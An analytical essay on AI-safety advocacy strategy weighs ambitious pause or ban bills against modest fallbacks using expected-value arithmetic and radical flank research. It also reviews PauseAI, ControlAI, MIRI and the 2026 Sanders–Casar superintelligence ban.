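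More useful proposals tend to be harder to adopt, but there are exceptions. Companies already want to protect their models from theft, so a security standard can be both useful and easy to adopt. A convincing demonstration of danger can also make a strict rule more acceptable without weakening it. But a weak standard may use up the attention that a stricter one needed, and some companies may adopt it mainly to look responsible, which critics call safety-washing.

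Some invented numbers show what an advocacy group has to weigh. A modest bill is worth 10 units of risk reduction and has a 60% chance of passing, so campaigning for it yields 6 on average. An ambitious bill is worth 50 and has a 10% chance, which yields 5. But when the ambitious bill fails, legislators may still pass the modest one. If *q* is the chance that they do, the ambitious campaign is worth

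0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × *q* × 10 = 5 + 9*q*

This is more than 6 if *q* is above one in nine, or about 11%. So the ambitious campaign would be the better choice even if it cut the modest bill's chance of passing from 60% to 12%.

That result depends heavily on the 10%, the number enthusiasts are most likely to exaggerate. The table shows how likely the modest bill must remain for the ambitious campaign to be worth more than 6.

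| Chance that the ambitious bill passes | Chance the modest bill needs afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1% | 56% |
| 2% | 51% |
| 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 11% |
| Over 12% | 0% |

If the ambitious bill has almost no chance of passing, proposing it first is worthwhile only if the modest bill, as the fallback, keeps almost all of its original 60% chance. The group's choice then depends on whether proposing the ambitious bill first raises or lowers the modest bill's chances.

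### The case for working within present limits

Leicht argued in a 2025 essay that building a mass movement would hurt the cause. He worried that paid organising would discredit genuine public support. He pointed out that a politician courts 5,000 activists because they may reveal a much larger public mood, not for their votes. He reported that senior Trump administration officials were already tracking who funded safety groups and dismissing advice they could link to the biggest donors.

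Few outsiders know much about AI safety, so one embarrassing ally can shape their opinion of the whole field. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired the broadcaster John Sherman to run its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after podcast clips surfaced in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories to "burn them down". He said he regretted the language.

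In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. According to Transformer, the man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group that wants a halt to frontier development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence, but its opponents could now link the group to violence.

Advocates also have limited time with legislators. A group that gets half an hour with a senator's staff can spend it on the wording of an audit requirement or on the case for a global treaty, but probably not both.

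Leicht's second essay, *Press Play To Continue*, appeared on 31 March 2026, six days after Sanders proposed stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. Ocasio-Cortez backed the plan in the House, but the U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), names only Sanders as introducing it. Leicht predicted that such a bill would attract the populist left and right and repel everyone between them. Sanders and Hawley had agreed before, for example on capping credit card interest, with little result. Worse, condemning the moratorium gave moderates an easy way to prove that they weren't against technology. Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected it within hours, in terms that included "idiocy" and "China First".

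Leicht also objects that the coalition might win a pause only in the United States. Chips, money and researchers would then eventually move to other countries, so a pause needs an enforceable treaty. A treaty takes years, but politicians would want a victory before the presidential primaries. He expects them to pass a domestic pause and promise to deal with the treaty later.

This changes the arithmetic. Suppose that half of the ambitious bill's 10% chance is a chance of a botched version that does harm worth −30. The first term falls from 5 to

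0.05 × 50 + 0.05 × (−30) = 1

and the modest bill now needs a 56% chance of passing afterwards, instead of 11%.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a detailed reply, objects that Leicht treats a pause like drawing again from a fixed set of possible futures, in which the present one happens to be better than average. A commenter pointed out that Sanders's bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safety laws. This fairly answers the charge that populists would forget about exports, but it doesn't show that the ban would survive negotiations. Leicht had also already objected that supply chains can move and that other countries have their own chips.

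Leicht proposes going in stages, starting with transparency rules and whistleblower protections. Governments would then build a supervised market for outside assessment, and legislators would write narrower, stronger rules to fix the problems assessors found. So he also thinks feasibility can change. He expects it to grow as officials learn more, and thinks demands for a pause could interrupt this process.

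### How a verdict of infeasibility can come true

One argument against treating feasibility as fixed is that advisers' judgments can be self-fulfilling. When they call a proposal infeasible, funders stop paying for work on it, nobody drafts the text, and legislators see no colleagues supporting it. The lack of support then looks like proof that the advisers were right.

A bill's support can depend on what one legislator believes about its chances. Suppose one senator will sponsor a licensing bill alone, a second will join if one colleague already has, a third if two have, and so on up to a fifth. All five become sponsors. But if an adviser tells the second senator that the bill is hopeless, she may decide to wait for two colleagues instead of one. Then neither she nor the remaining three join, and the bill has a single sponsor. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described chains of this kind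 in 1978. They matter only among people who are nearly willing, and won't win over a senator who opposes licensing on principle.

Some advocates call a policy "orphaned" if many experts consider it useful but no organisation is working to pass it. Ambitious policies seem especially likely to be orphaned if every group looks for something it can win this year. One response was that people agree more about the risks than about the solutions, and that groups already push too many separate ideas. On this view, groups might do better to explain the dangers and unite behind a few red lines, meaning risks that no developer may take. The reply was that groups rarely drop their own projects after sharing plans, because they have different funders and principles.

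Writing a good law also takes time, and a crisis may not leave much. The economist Milton Friedman argued that governments in a crisis turn to whatever ideas are already available, so he saw his job as keeping alternatives alive until the impossible became inevitable. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* applied similar reasoning to AI, predicting that many ideas considered absurd might become mainstream as the technology advanced, especially if advocates pushed them.

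The return of approval powers in 2026 supports part of this argument. Advisers who had dismissed licensing in 2025 would have had nothing ready when senators began to discuss blocking unsafe models. But new capabilities and the attack on Hugging Face caused much of the shift, and people who had kept quiet about licensing could take advantage of it too. Friedman's advice also requires only that someone draft the idea and keep it current, which a think tank can do without a public campaign.

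### What the pause campaigns have achieved

PauseAI's protests have been small. In March 2026 the head of its American branch spoke at a march on AI companies in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The group has had more success with letters. In August 2025 its British branch got 60 British politicians to sign a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety testing. The letter got national press coverage but did not produce a law.

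ControlAI, a small nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has relied mainly on private briefings for legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the British Parliament had publicly backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. This support suggests that many politicians had avoided the subject because nobody had asked them about it. But the King's Speech five months later contained no AI bill, and the politicians who backed the campaign could do little to pass one.

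The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent two decades mostly on technical research before it began addressing the public. In September 2025, its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. MIRI researchers later published a draft treaty. In February 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares met Sanders at MIRI's offices.

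Sanders introduced the data centre moratorium the next month. Its text cites AI scientists' warnings and an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, and by September he wanted such a ban too. This is the best evidence that a pause campaign has influenced a bill, though Sanders had been campaigning on AI and jobs since at least October 2025, and his September announcement referred to the Hugging Face attack. The meeting is more likely to have changed his demands than to have led him to take up the subject.

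### Radical flanks in other movements

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates a radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if they discredit the whole movement. In a 1984 study of the American civil rights movement, Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate Black organisations rose in the 1960s as more militant groups became prominent. Donors may also have been responding to the moderates' own victories.

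In experiments by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), about 2,800 people read descriptions of animal rights and climate groups. People supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a radical one, even though the description of the moderate group stayed the same. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, had this effect, but a radical agenda did not. This suggests that campaigners for an AI pause may not increase support for more moderate groups, because their demands are radical but their tactics are mostly letters, marches and books.

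The effect outside the laboratory looks small. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway for several days. Researchers surveyed about 1,400 people before and after, and support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Neither study measured whether any legislation passed.

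Violent protest is more clearly risky. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated in 2020 that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in the 1968 presidential election, while nonviolent protests earlier in the decade had helped the Democrats.

A closer parallel to an ambitious bill is the pension plan that Francis Townsend, a retired Californian doctor, promoted during the Depression. It would have paid $200 a month to everyone over 60 who stopped working and spent the money within 30 days. Economists thought the plan absurdly expensive, but clubs supporting it spread across the country. Frances Perkins, the labour secretary, recalled President Roosevelt telling her that Congress could not withstand the pressure for the plan without a real system of old-age insurance. Roosevelt signed the Social Security Act in 1935.

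Even here the radicals don't deserve all the credit, because in June 1934, before the clubs spread, Roosevelt had already appointed the committee that designed the act. The clubs probably made it harder for Congress to drop the pensions. Unlike pause campaigners, they also had a very large number of members who would vote on the issue.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on the 23rd. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, companies that broke the ban would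 face a "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

The bill defines superintelligence very broadly. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that could match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill also targets "precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. If so, the sponsors would have to defend taking existing products away from their users.

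Bernie Sanders's bill has unusual supporters. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming Democratic senator from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. But *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) notes that the bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when he will probably chair the committee on health, education and labour. He could then hold hearings on AI and jobs, but another senator would still decide whether the Commerce Committee voted on the ban.

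President Trump told the United Nations that September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, so a ban that needs his signature probably belongs in the top row of the table of chances. Its value before 2029 therefore depends almost entirely on how it affects other bills. Sanders seems to partly agree. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now."

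Several other measures did appear around the same time, but the order of events gives the ban less credit than a quick glance suggests.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Could the ban have prompted it? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Stop Rogue AI Act, with voluntary guidelines | No, its sponsors introduced it the day Sanders announced the ban |
| 10 September | Reports that the Thune talks were close to producing a bill | Unlikely, since the talks must have begun earlier |
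| 18–22 September | AI plans from Governors Newsom and Moore | Possibly, but both may run for president anyway |
| 29 September | Representative Ro Khanna's bill | Plausibly, because it includes a narrower ban |
| 19 November | SAFE AI Act | Possibly, but the election came in between |
| 3 December | MONITOR Act | Possibly, though Schiff had studied AI for years |

Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes Khanna's plan for a temporary ban on recursive AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, as part of a larger bill to regulate the industry. In November Casar, a sponsor of the sweeping ban, called a ban of this kind a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason. His move towards Khanna's narrower ban is how an ambitious demand is supposed to work. But Khanna is also a progressive, and neither man's support shows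 that a moderate has changed position.

One moderate group did contrast its own position with the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". His group already wanted tougher rules, so this example shows how a radical flank can help moderates present themselves, but it doesn't show that the ban won them any votes.

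In March Leicht had argued that the radicals could not help moderates, because no moderate was offering a gentler version of a pause. By December there was one, the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, as the ban would, but without a pause or prison terms. There is also little sign so far of the backlash he predicted, since Hashim and colleagues could count three serious bills with blocking powers ten weeks after Sanders unveiled the ban. The backlash may still come in 2027, when those bills will need Republican votes and their opponents will have a reason to describe them all as first steps towards Sanders's plan. The ban will have hurt the fallback if Republican senators who were open to a blocking power in 2026 start rejecting it as a first step towards that plan, and helped if they support the MONITOR Act or something close to it as the sensible alternative.
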